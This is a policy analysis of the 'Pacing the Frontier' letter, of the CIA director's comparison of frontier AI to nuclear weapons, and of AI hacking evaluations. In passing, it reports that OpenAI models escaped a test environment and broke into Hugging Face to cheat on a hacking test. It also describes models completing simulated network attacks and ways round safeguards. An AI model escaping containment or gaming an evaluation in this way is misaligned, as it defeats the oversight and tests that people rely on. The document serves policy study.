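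The distinction matters to the people involved. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had spoken to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down at some point with the support of a third party. But the misleading headlines did have some basis in comments individual signatories published below the letter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote there that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". He was speaking for himself, as a notice above the comments makes clear, but a hurried editor could easily have treated the most dramatic comment as the signatories' shared position.

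The news that month also encouraged the stronger reading. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Nearly every report on the letter mentions the incident. It helps explain the attention the letter received, but explains less fully why people signed. The letter does not mention the break-in, and Anthropic had already raised the letter's main concern, automated research, when it called on June 4 for an internationally coordinated way to pause. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many signatories had "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

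By September, some of the headlines matched the views of at least one prominent signatory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities to give work on preventing the risks time to keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These later positions do not change what more than 1,300 people agreed to in July.

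### Objections to the letter

"It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. The signatories answer that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. This is a fairly good answer, since a company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to rivals who carried on, but it does not fully excuse the companies. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had made OpenAI pause its own model training, so a single company can evidently stop for a short time. OpenAI's published rules also commit it to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until it has better controls. Schulman made a friendlier version of Sinofsky's point in his comment on the letter, asking the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

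The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories partly anticipate this question by asking for an international effort, but they do not explain why China would join one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States could usefully begin alone. They reason that if American models were weaker, Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal, so their progress would slow too. This is plausible, but the effect would be smaller the more Chinese companies can discover for themselves, and they could still overtake American companies even if their progress slowed.

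Open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, make the problem harder. The Signal points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, later rules can bind only the companies that kept their models closed. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba announced new open-weight models in the same two weeks as the letter.

Four days earlier, 235 companies and organisations had begun signing another open letter, which defended open-weight models against possible restrictions. Willison thought the letter was a reasonable precaution after what had happened to Fable 5. OpenAI later signed it and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web treated the two campaigns as opposites. They are compatible in principle, since a government could allow companies to publish models and still limit how fast they automate research. In practice, though, a limit on a few large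 companies would achieve less if the published models were more capable.

Some critics also suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web fairly calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". The letter proposes no rule that could have this effect, but it could lead to one. OpenAI had a part in wording the letter, so the critics have reason to watch what the company asks for next.

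### The Institute for Progress's assessment

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank in Washington, published the most thorough response to the letter. Its researchers complained that the signatories gave no specific justification for their claims, and examined the evidence themselves. They divided the argument into three claims: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. The first claim is stronger than the one in the letter, where the signatories say only that the companies "believe they could be close" and do not use the word "fully".

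IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. It cited an estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had been doubling about every seven months. There were also signs that models were getting better at choosing which experiments to run, though this is harder to measure. IFP reports that in one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%, with five to seven days each. A simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028.

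It was less clear that automation was already making AI improve faster. Anthropic's own measurements showed faster improvement since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, had found no recent acceleration as of August. IFP also considered that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for example if companies ran short of computing power or each new discovery took more work than the last. Much of the evidence on both halves of this question comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the letter. IFP rightly concluded that policymakers need more than "open letters and private studies from AI companies", and recommended that the companies publish much more about how they use AI in their research.

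On the second claim, IFP thought that automated research could bring dangers forward and leave people with less oversight of them. It gave three examples:

- AI might make an attack possible before anyone can prepare a defence. IFP was more worried about this in biology than in computer security, where defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it.
- Companies might lose control of models that improve faster than their monitoring does. The OpenAI break-in showed that some already struggle with this.
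- A company that kept its best models to itself could gain a great deal of economic or political power over everyone else.

IFP judged these risks plausible but hard to evaluate, and serious enough to justify preparation.

IFP objected most to the third claim, arguing that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies, some of which would delay useful things such as new medicines. It proposed a narrower, conditional version. The government and companies would first work out which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have incentives to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI, finding new uses for it, or making further automation safer.

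IFP's proposal is a considerable improvement on the letter because people who disagree about the future could accept it. Someone who doubts that AI research will speed up much can agree to a threshold because they expect nobody to reach it. IFP also pointed out that AI might still improve much faster under such a system than it does today. But most of the difficulty lies in setting the thresholds, which IFP left for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work out with companies and outside experts. A threshold would also be of little use if a model passed it in a few days, before anyone had measured the change.

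IFP made 23 recommendations, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the center and a joint programme with industry to build technology for checking compliance. It wanted the United States to use its talks with China to prepare guidelines on rapid AI progress, while tightening controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. It estimated that American models were about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that a longer lead would give the United States more time to be careful. China may well see this as an attempt to hold it back, which would make cooperation harder. IFP replied that a larger lead would also give Washington more bargaining power.

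### The letter beside Ratcliffe's remark

Reporters do not seem to have connected the letter with Ratcliffe's comparison. No article from late July or August in English, Spanish, Vietnamese or Russian is known to mention both, although a local newspaper or a paywalled site may have published one. By the end of July his remark was four weeks old, and much of the American press had given it little coverage.

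A few reports raised related issues without mentioning the CIA director. Nolan placed the letter in the context of two months in which the administration had restricted and released frontier models "with few rules or transparency", and added that some experts wanted a deal akin to nuclear arms control. The Signal noted that Washington had spent the year deciding who could use the companies' models, whereas the signatories wanted a way to see how quickly companies were developing their next ones.

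Axios quoted two signatories at OpenAI who also made nuclear comparisons. Gao compared the moment when AI becomes able to improve itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and Alex Zhao compared the race between companies to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Zhao worried that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks. In another comment on the letter, Will Yager of Anthropic likened AI to splitting the atom, because both could bring immense benefit and immense risk. All three were describing a process or a discovery, while Ratcliffe was describing what finished models can do.

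The texts themselves have more in common than this lack of coverage suggests, but they put the same facts to different uses.

| | Ratcliffe's prepared text, June 30 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Future speed of AI | He cannot predict it | "Hard to predict" |
| Main danger | Adversaries who master the technology first | AI that people cannot understand or control |
| Competition | A reason for the CIA to hurry | The reason nobody can slow down alone |
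| Other countries | Mostly adversaries to outdo | Needed for an international effort |
| What to do next | Adopt AI quickly and accept some risk | Build the means to slow development |

Ratcliffe and the signatories disagree most strongly about other countries. Ratcliffe told his audience that the CIA must master new technology "better than our adversaries", and tied its work to keeping the United States "the dominant superpower in the world". The signatories do not name an adversary. One of them, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, wrote "as a foreign national" that an effort with American support was essential to everyone's freedom and prosperity. The June 12 order had applied to Anthropic's foreign staff too.

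Ratcliffe and the signatories disagree less about speed than the table suggests, because he was talking about how quickly the CIA adopts AI and they about how quickly companies develop it. The CIA could buy existing models quickly while companies took longer to develop the next ones. Under IFP's version of pacing, the CIA might even get existing models sooner, since companies that crossed a threshold would put more of their effort into spreading what they already had.

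IFP also recommended that the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI gather more intelligence on Chinese AI companies and help American ones guard against spies. One purpose would be to find out whether Chinese companies were breaking commitments to manage the risks. An agreement to pace AI would need that kind of information, because neither country could safely rely on the other's word.

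## How far frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons

Ratcliffe most likely made the comparison because frontier models had recently become much better at breaking into computers. That alone does not make a model much like a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, hard to make and owned only by governments, and a model could share some of these features without the others.

### The evidence on hacking

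Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, on April 7, 2026, but declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

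Some security professionals thought the alarm was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but he thought policymakers' reaction went beyond what was known about its practical effects.

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and took a position between the two. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing the code to exploit it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they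 had also begun spending far more on the search. When the model examined curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out something closer to a whole attack by itself, using simulated networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on these tests in April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was weakly defended, and AISI had left a way in.

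AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a harder range with no planted entry point. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI gave the models the goal of recovering the scrambled password of the research systems' administrator account, but no method. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

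GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Next Web's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), describes the fastest run, which cost about $50 and took a third of the median time.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, and that a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines already inside the network. Antivirus-style software was running, but no security team was watching. Other conditions made the task harder, since the models had no internet access or human help and the network had no employees to trick. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network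 on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, still often failed on harder targets. The security company Irregular tested it on real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

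### From a break-in to mass harm

Tests on a simulated network without active defenders can show that a model can plan a long attack, recover from failures and find a route the network's designers did not plan. They can also show how much an attack would cost. At $168 per attempt, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

AISI's test could not show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do any damage. To cause a blackout, an attacker with an administrator's password would still have to reach the equipment that runs the grid, defeat its safety systems and keep engineers from restoring power by hand. Killing about as many people as a nuclear attack would probably require failures in many places at once, lasting long enough to cut off water, food or medical care.

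Evidence from real networks is more modest than the test results. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November British officials saw a surge in the number of flaws found, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

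Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This partly supports Evans, although much of the activity involved cheap open models rather than the most capable ones. The NCSC expects worse, and in the headline of *Cyber chief* it predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

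The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. The evidence on hacking doesn't point to deaths on anything near that scale. Biology may support the comparison better, since a new disease could kill that many people. The historian Ferguson (2026) raises this danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, but his evidence is a conversation with a technologist who imagined a model designing a "respiratory AIDS".

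### Eight points of comparison

Scale of harm is only one of the features of frontier models that matter for government policy, and different policies depend on different features.

| Feature | Policy if models are like nuclear weapons | Policy if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Pay almost any price to prevent a single use | Accept that some attacks will succeed, and spend on repair and recovery |
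| Ownership | Government ownership and command | Laws and contracts that bind companies |
| Copying | Guard the stock and count it | Prevent the first leak, and prepare for rivals to catch up |
| Scarce inputs | Deny the material and so prevent the weapon | Use controls on chips to gain time |
| Civilian use | Ban private possession | Allow general use, with limits on dangerous tasks or customers |
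| Inspection | A treaty with inspectors who measure and count | Checks on data centres, and tests of the models |
| Deterrence | Threaten retaliation | Make attacks fail |
| Tracing | Hold the state responsible that supplied the weapon | Keep records of who uses which model |

Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in 1946 the US Congress gave a government commission ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Private companies own the leading American models, so a president who wants to restrict a model needs legal power over the company. Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview, two months before the Commerce Department imposed its own limits on Mythos 5.

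Frontier AI most closely resembles nuclear weapons in its dependence on scarce inputs. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and China cannot buy the Dutch machines needed to produce them. But chips are a looser constraint than uranium. Physics sets the minimum amount of material for a bomb, whereas the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls as methods improve. Chips are also far more widespread. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that the United States alone has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. Chip controls can slow a rival's efforts to train a frontier model, but they do much less to stop someone from running a finished one.

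The lead that such controls protect is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best of them was GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that led SecurityLab to doubt the limits on GPT-5.6. It performed about as well as Anthropic models from November and February, before the leap to Mythos Preview, so the limits could still have kept some capabilities from a hostile government for a while. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China has already matched the new hacking abilities or will do so in slightly less than a year.

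Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A power station usually runs on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI weights can be used to repair a bank's software or attack it. Companies have tried to separate these uses by varying the safeguards and the customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Since October, Anthropic has also offered security professionals three levels of access. These arrangements allow ordinary use, but they depend on safeguards that people can sometimes get around, as the Amazon researchers did in June.

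Inspectors would also find a model harder to assess than a stockpile. They could see a large data centre and measure its electricity use without learning what its computers were doing. Testing the model helps, but a poor result may only mean that the testers did not give it enough time or computing power. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can do many tasks with more reasoning that they fail with little. An agreement of the kind the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories want would need new ways of checking compliance, beyond those nuclear inspectors use.

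To the extent that nuclear deterrence works, it does so because each side knows that the other could still strike back after an attack. A state cannot advertise a cyberattack this way, because a rival who sees it may be able to repair the flaw it exploits. Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who argues that models like Mythos favour the attacker, since an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find and fix them all. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also thinks attackers can use AI more freely for now. But a good defence can make a cyberattack fail, while no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear strike. Governments therefore have more reason to pay for routine work such as updating old software.

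Retaliation also requires knowing whom to blame. Satellites and radar can show where a missile came from, and debris from a smuggled bomb may help to identify the source of its material. A hacker is harder to trace when working through other people's computers with a model that thousands of others have downloaded. Use of a model that runs on a company's own servers is easier to trace because the company can keep records, which is how Anthropic caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude. Some attacks may have no enemy behind them. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) covers the July break-in at Hugging Face, which no government or criminal had ordered.

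### Stealing weights and stealing uranium

Theft shows the differences in copying most clearly. Suppose thieves take highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the quantity the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as potentially enough for one bomb. They have to carry it past guards and radiation detectors, and a careful count will reveal that the owner has 25 kilograms less. The thieves then have to design and build a weapon, which is difficult, and success gives them only one. If the police recover the uranium before the weapon is built, the danger from that theft is over.

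Thieves could steal a frontier model by copying its weights. The largest openly published models take up roughly a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner would still have the original, so the only sign of the theft might be an unusual transfer of data. To run the model, the thieves would need at least a server with several advanced chips, but they would not need to build anything new. Classifiers that run separately on the company's servers would not come with the weights, and AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. The thieves could run as many copies as their chips allowed, and recovering the drive would achieve little if they had already made another copy.

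A model's weights are in this respect more like a bomb's design than its fuel. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the American plutonium design to the Soviet Union. The Soviets could not test a bomb until August 1949, partly because they had to produce the plutonium. The need for chips could also delay someone who stole a model, but for much less time, because companies around the world already own chips or rent them out.

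Stolen weights go out of date, to the victim's benefit, whereas uranium-235 will still be usable in a bomb centuries from now. A stolen model may be only months ahead of what anyone can download, and it becomes less useful for hacking as defenders repair the flaws it can find. Preventing the theft matters most because nobody can undo it, but a government that delays it by half a year still benefits if defenders use the time.

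### Nuclear history or electricity?

Ferguson's paper appeared on June 2, four weeks before Ratcliffe's speech, and makes a fuller case for learning from nuclear history. He thinks AI plainly could be a weapon of mass destruction. He likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and fears that China may act before America can use its advantage. China's obvious move would be to take control of shipping to Taiwan, and so of the island's chip factories, perhaps just by claiming the right to collect customs duties. To avoid a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, he wants the two countries to agree on arms control now and to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. He also wants AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

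Ferguson's argument is more persuasive as a warning about fear between rivals than as a plan. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, whereas Ferguson says Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. He argues that China should want to negotiate because it is behind, but he also says the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. In 1946, they rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

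Pruet and colleagues argue instead that general-purpose technologies and long-term economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons. Clockmakers developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation, for example, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The history of electricity suggests that the effects may come slowly, because factory owners at first used it only to replace their existing central source of power. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well the armed forces absorbed it. On this view, a government should worry less about who has a particular model and more about computing power, skills and how quickly its institutions change. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the technology, but the historical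 argument does not depend on that interest.

Ferguson answers the electricity model by arguing that fission was a general-purpose discovery too. Scientists saw early on that it could produce both energy and bombs, and governments built the bomb first. The world now has about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because one reactor can supply a city for decades and most warheads sit in storage. But the order of events supports his view that frightened governments may develop a technology's military uses long before the public sees much benefit.

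People who favour the electricity model can use the same history to argue against Ferguson. He blames the decline in nuclear power's share of electricity partly on political overreaction to a few accidents, and thinks the resulting use of fossil fuels did far more harm than the accidents. If he is right, treating AI as a weapon first could do similar harm by stopping people from developing medicines or safer software. He accepts that the models have "hugely powerful uses", but his proposal to keep the most advanced ones from the public would put some of those uses at risk.

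The two sides agree more than their examples suggest. Ferguson calls his analogy "admittedly imperfect", and Pruet and colleagues think the closest precedent for AI may be the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together and avoiding disaster took "a great degree of luck". They also describe how a general-purpose technology could upset nuclear deterrence. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, a decade would bring a century's worth of progress. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but at that speed AI would make nuclear war more likely even if nobody used a model as a weapon.

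## What the comparison shows about US national-security thinking

A poor comparison can still reveal how the people who use it think. Ratcliffe said the phrase came out of talks with the president's advisers, and officials at that level help to decide what AI companies may sell and what the government buys. The remark has at least four plausible readings:

- Non-proliferation: frontier models are a dangerous capability, and the government should keep them from other states and groups.
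- Arms race: they are a source of power, and the United States should build and use them faster than its rivals.
- Oversight: they are too dangerous for companies to release without the government having a say.
- Figure of speech: Ratcliffe wanted a dramatic way to say that AI matters, and had no policy in mind.

Several of these can be true together. For example, after 1945 the United States tried to keep the bomb from other countries while building more of its own. The CIA director has no authority over exports or product releases, so the government's actions are better evidence of what the administration thought than of what Ratcliffe meant.

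### What Ratcliffe had said before

Ratcliffe made most of the arms-race argument in January 2025, in *Ratcliffe Opening Statement*, which he prepared for his Senate confirmation hearing. He called technology "both a tool and a target" for the CIA. Officers use it for everything from spy gadgets to the language models that help analysts, and the agency has to find out what adversaries can do with AI, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. He admitted that the CIA had struggled to keep up as innovation moved to private companies. He argued that more had to be done because America's adversaries, above all China, understood that whoever won the race in emerging technologies "will dominate the world of tomorrow".

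In the statement, Ratcliffe mentioned nuclear weapons only when discussing Iran's progress towards a bomb and the danger of war with a nuclear power. He discussed AI at some length without comparing it to them. By June 2026 he had added the nuclear comparison to an argument he was already making. The most likely reason is the jump in AI models' hacking ability that spring, though he has not said so.

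He had also drawn on nuclear history in a January 2025 interview, when he talked about national laboratories modelled on the Manhattan Project. Others in Washington used the same model. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A year later, Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to research at the Energy Department's laboratories, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

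All of this language is about building something quickly. It treats the bomb as an achievement and has little to do with who else might get one. "Digital nuclear weapons" is more ambiguous because it compares the finished product to a weapon, which also evokes the danger. Ratcliffe had also moved away from the Manhattan Project in practice. The government owned that project's factories and their output, even where a company such as DuPont ran them, whereas in June 2026 Ratcliffe was presenting the CIA as a customer that wanted to be easier to sell to.

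### Keeping the models from other countries

The June 12 order is the best evidence for the non-proliferation reading. Commerce feared that foreign military intelligence services would get Anthropic's models, and it was willing to cut off every foreigner to prevent that. The government also restricts foreign access to nuclear technology, but there it usually distinguishes between allies and enemies.

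How the order ended fits this reading less well. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market after training a classifier that stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. That is a good result for a software fix, but it would not be an acceptable standard for guarding uranium. An attacker who can try hundreds of times needs only one attempt to work, although repeated attempts would also make Anthropic more likely to notice. The administration seems to have treated Fable 5 as a product with a dangerous defect that the company could fix and then keep selling.

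A defender of the non-proliferation reading could answer that the government cared about the capability, not the model itself. If Fable 5's safeguards block access to its hacking skills, foreigners can use the rest of it safely. Mythos 5, which lacks those cybersecurity safeguards, stayed with selected partners. This position is coherent and fits Ratcliffe's wording, since he compared the models' *capabilities* to weapons. But limiting Mythos 5 to partners was Anthropic's own policy, and once Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, the June 12 letter no longer stopped the company from changing that policy.

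The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Ratcliffe was reporting earlier conversations, perhaps from when the order was in force or under consideration, so he may have been describing how people around the president talked in mid-June, when they were more alarmed. Commerce may also have withdrawn the order for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as the order's doubtful legal basis. The timing does count against the idea that the comparison committed the administration to anything, since officials let a frontier model back onto the open market the morning after Ratcliffe made it.

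American policy on chips was also mixed. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to vetted buyers in China, with the US government taking a share of the proceeds. A government whose main aim was to deny China frontier AI would probably not do that, since chips are the scarcest thing a rival needs. In an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News this December, Ratcliffe was vague, according to the Associated Press, about whether advanced American chips had been smuggled into China. He did not want to give "a classified answer in an unclassified setting", and said the CIA's job was to identify such concerns and make sure policymakers knew about them.

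### Building faster than rivals

The administration was much more consistent about speed. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the military. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a commentary published by the national-security website The Cipher Brief. Six months later, Ratcliffe made nearly the same argument when he refused to wait for a risk-free approach.

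Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI is consistent with this view. It told agencies to adopt models quickly and, according to Bloomberg, to seek assurances of uninterrupted access. The second instruction makes particular sense if officials think of AI as part of an arsenal, because a commander cannot rely on a weapon that its manufacturer can switch off. Anthropic's limits on military use had raised that possibility, and the CIA would have the same worry about any model it came to depend on.

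Spending is a fair test of how seriously a government takes an arms race, and The Cipher Brief complains that after Hegseth's announcement "the budget did not follow". It argues that a three-month lead in model quality can vanish if the other side is quicker to put its models to military use. It says China can direct its technology companies to help its armed forces tomorrow, while the United States "has to pass a bill first". This exaggerates the difference, since the US military was already using AI in its operations against Iran and the CIA made nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year under a framework it had introduced itself. The point about the budget is stronger, because without new money agencies have to cut something else to pay for new systems.

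Two of the government's decisions are hard to explain if it was thinking only about speed in an AI race. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk discouraged the armed forces from using some of the best models, and the White House was soon looking for ways around it. The June 12 order denied Anthropic's foreign engineers access to the models they were helping to improve.

"Arsenal" is also an odd word for much of what Ratcliffe wanted. In his prepared text, he says the CIA must give new tools "to every officer in every position", and that more officers must become as comfortable with code as with running human sources. A state keeps nearly all of its own personnel away from its nuclear arsenal. The comparison works better for the CIA's offensive and defensive cyber work, which he describes as a way to "deter, degrade, and disrupt attacks on our critical infrastructure".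 He uses "deter", a word long associated with nuclear weapons, about attacks on infrastructure in general, before he turns to frontier models.

### A say over what companies release

The government gained some influence over releases, and that influence outlasted the controls. Trump's executive order on "covered frontier models" provides for up to 30 days of early government access to a model. The threshold for covered models is classified, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has a role in the process. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

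The NSA's involvement suggests that officials saw these models mainly in terms of hacking and espionage. The agency breaks into foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive systems. It could use early access to warn the owners of vulnerable software before a model goes on sale. It could also learn what the model can do for its own operations, which would make the order part of the arms race as well. Thirty days is long enough for serious testing, given that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into the hardest network the UK's AI Security Institute had built, but it may be too short to fix every problem found.

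The government has an obvious reason to classify the threshold. Publishing the exact level of hacking ability that worries it could give adversaries a hint about its own weaknesses, and companies could design models to stay just below the line. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the threshold equally to a company they like and one they are fighting in court. Critics had called the June restrictions a licensing system without published rules, and that objection also applies to a secret threshold.

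The government's powers over AI are still modest by nuclear standards. It took ownership of fissile material in 1946, but in 2026 it was asking only for a 30-day head start on a product that a private company would then sell. That would be a strange compromise if officials believed the comparison literally.

By October the White House had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and Ratcliffe's superior, in charge of AI policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The job includes leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which are well outside an intelligence chief's usual work. The appointment is consistent with the government increasingly seeing AI companies as a national-security concern. It may equally show that Trump trusted Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with long experience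 of regulating companies.

None of this establishes that officials used nuclear language to justify their say over releases. Commerce issued its order before Ratcliffe spoke, citing the risk from foreign military intelligence. OpenAI complied without anyone publicly mentioning nuclear weapons. AFP's reading of the speech as a tacit defence of the policy would be better supported if other officials had repeated the phrase when arguing for the restrictions.

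### A phrase without a policy

Much of the evidence suggests that the comparison reveals little about US national-security thinking. Ratcliffe hedged it, gave it one sentence and asked for no new powers. The CIA left it out when promoting the speech on X. The executive branch had already chosen its policies on exports and military adoption, and it did not change them to match the comparison.

This explanation is incomplete for two reasons. First, Ratcliffe attributed the idea to talks with many advisers on both security and the economy, which is unusual for a throwaway line. Second, he returned to it in December and gave a reason that matched what he had told the Senate almost two years earlier. Someone repeating a slogan without much thought would be less likely to do that.

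It is unclear how widely officials shared the comparison. Ratcliffe named none of the advisers, and Văn Khoa, who reported that such comparisons were spreading, did not identify anyone who made them. The clearest official examples are the references to the Manhattan Project, but an official can want another Manhattan Project without believing that AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

### What the Biden administration had already said

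Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the fullest earlier account of the American position in an October 2024 speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He was introducing a National Security Memorandum on AI, which he called the country's first strategy for using AI and managing its risks in national security.

Sullivan listed nuclear weapons, electrification, space flight and the internet among earlier leaps in technology, then explained how AI differed from them. He said AI was developing faster. For example, researchers had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins by 2018, and Google DeepMind's AI had predicted hundreds of millions by 2022. He also said AI's future was unusually uncertain, since some experts he had met expected explosive growth within the decade and others thought progress would soon level off. Finally, he said private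 companies were leading the work. The government had played an early and decisive part in nuclear physics, but not in most of the recent progress in AI.

The private development of frontier AI is the biggest obstacle to applying nuclear policy to it. Sullivan thought private development had given America a lead and spared taxpayers the cost of training the models. It also meant that the government had to protect fair competition and civil liberties, and ensure that companies' systems were safe, without owning any of them.

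Sullivan argued for speed in much the same terms as Ratcliffe. He warned that the United States could have the best models and still fall behind if its competitors used theirs sooner. He compared this to having the best team and losing because "we didn't put it on the field". He wanted agencies to adopt the most advanced systems soon after companies developed them, and to make buying from new suppliers easier.

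| Subject | Sullivan, October 2024 | Trump administration, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting AI | Faster than rivals | The same, in Hegseth's strategy, the June memorandum and Ratcliffe's speech |
| Theft by adversaries | A "top-tier intelligence priority" | Ratcliffe presents the CIA as a safeguard against it |
| Advanced chips | Limit strategic competitors' access | Some limits kept, but H200 sales to China allowed |
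| Tests before release | Part of the strategy | Early access, and tests of GPT-5.6 |
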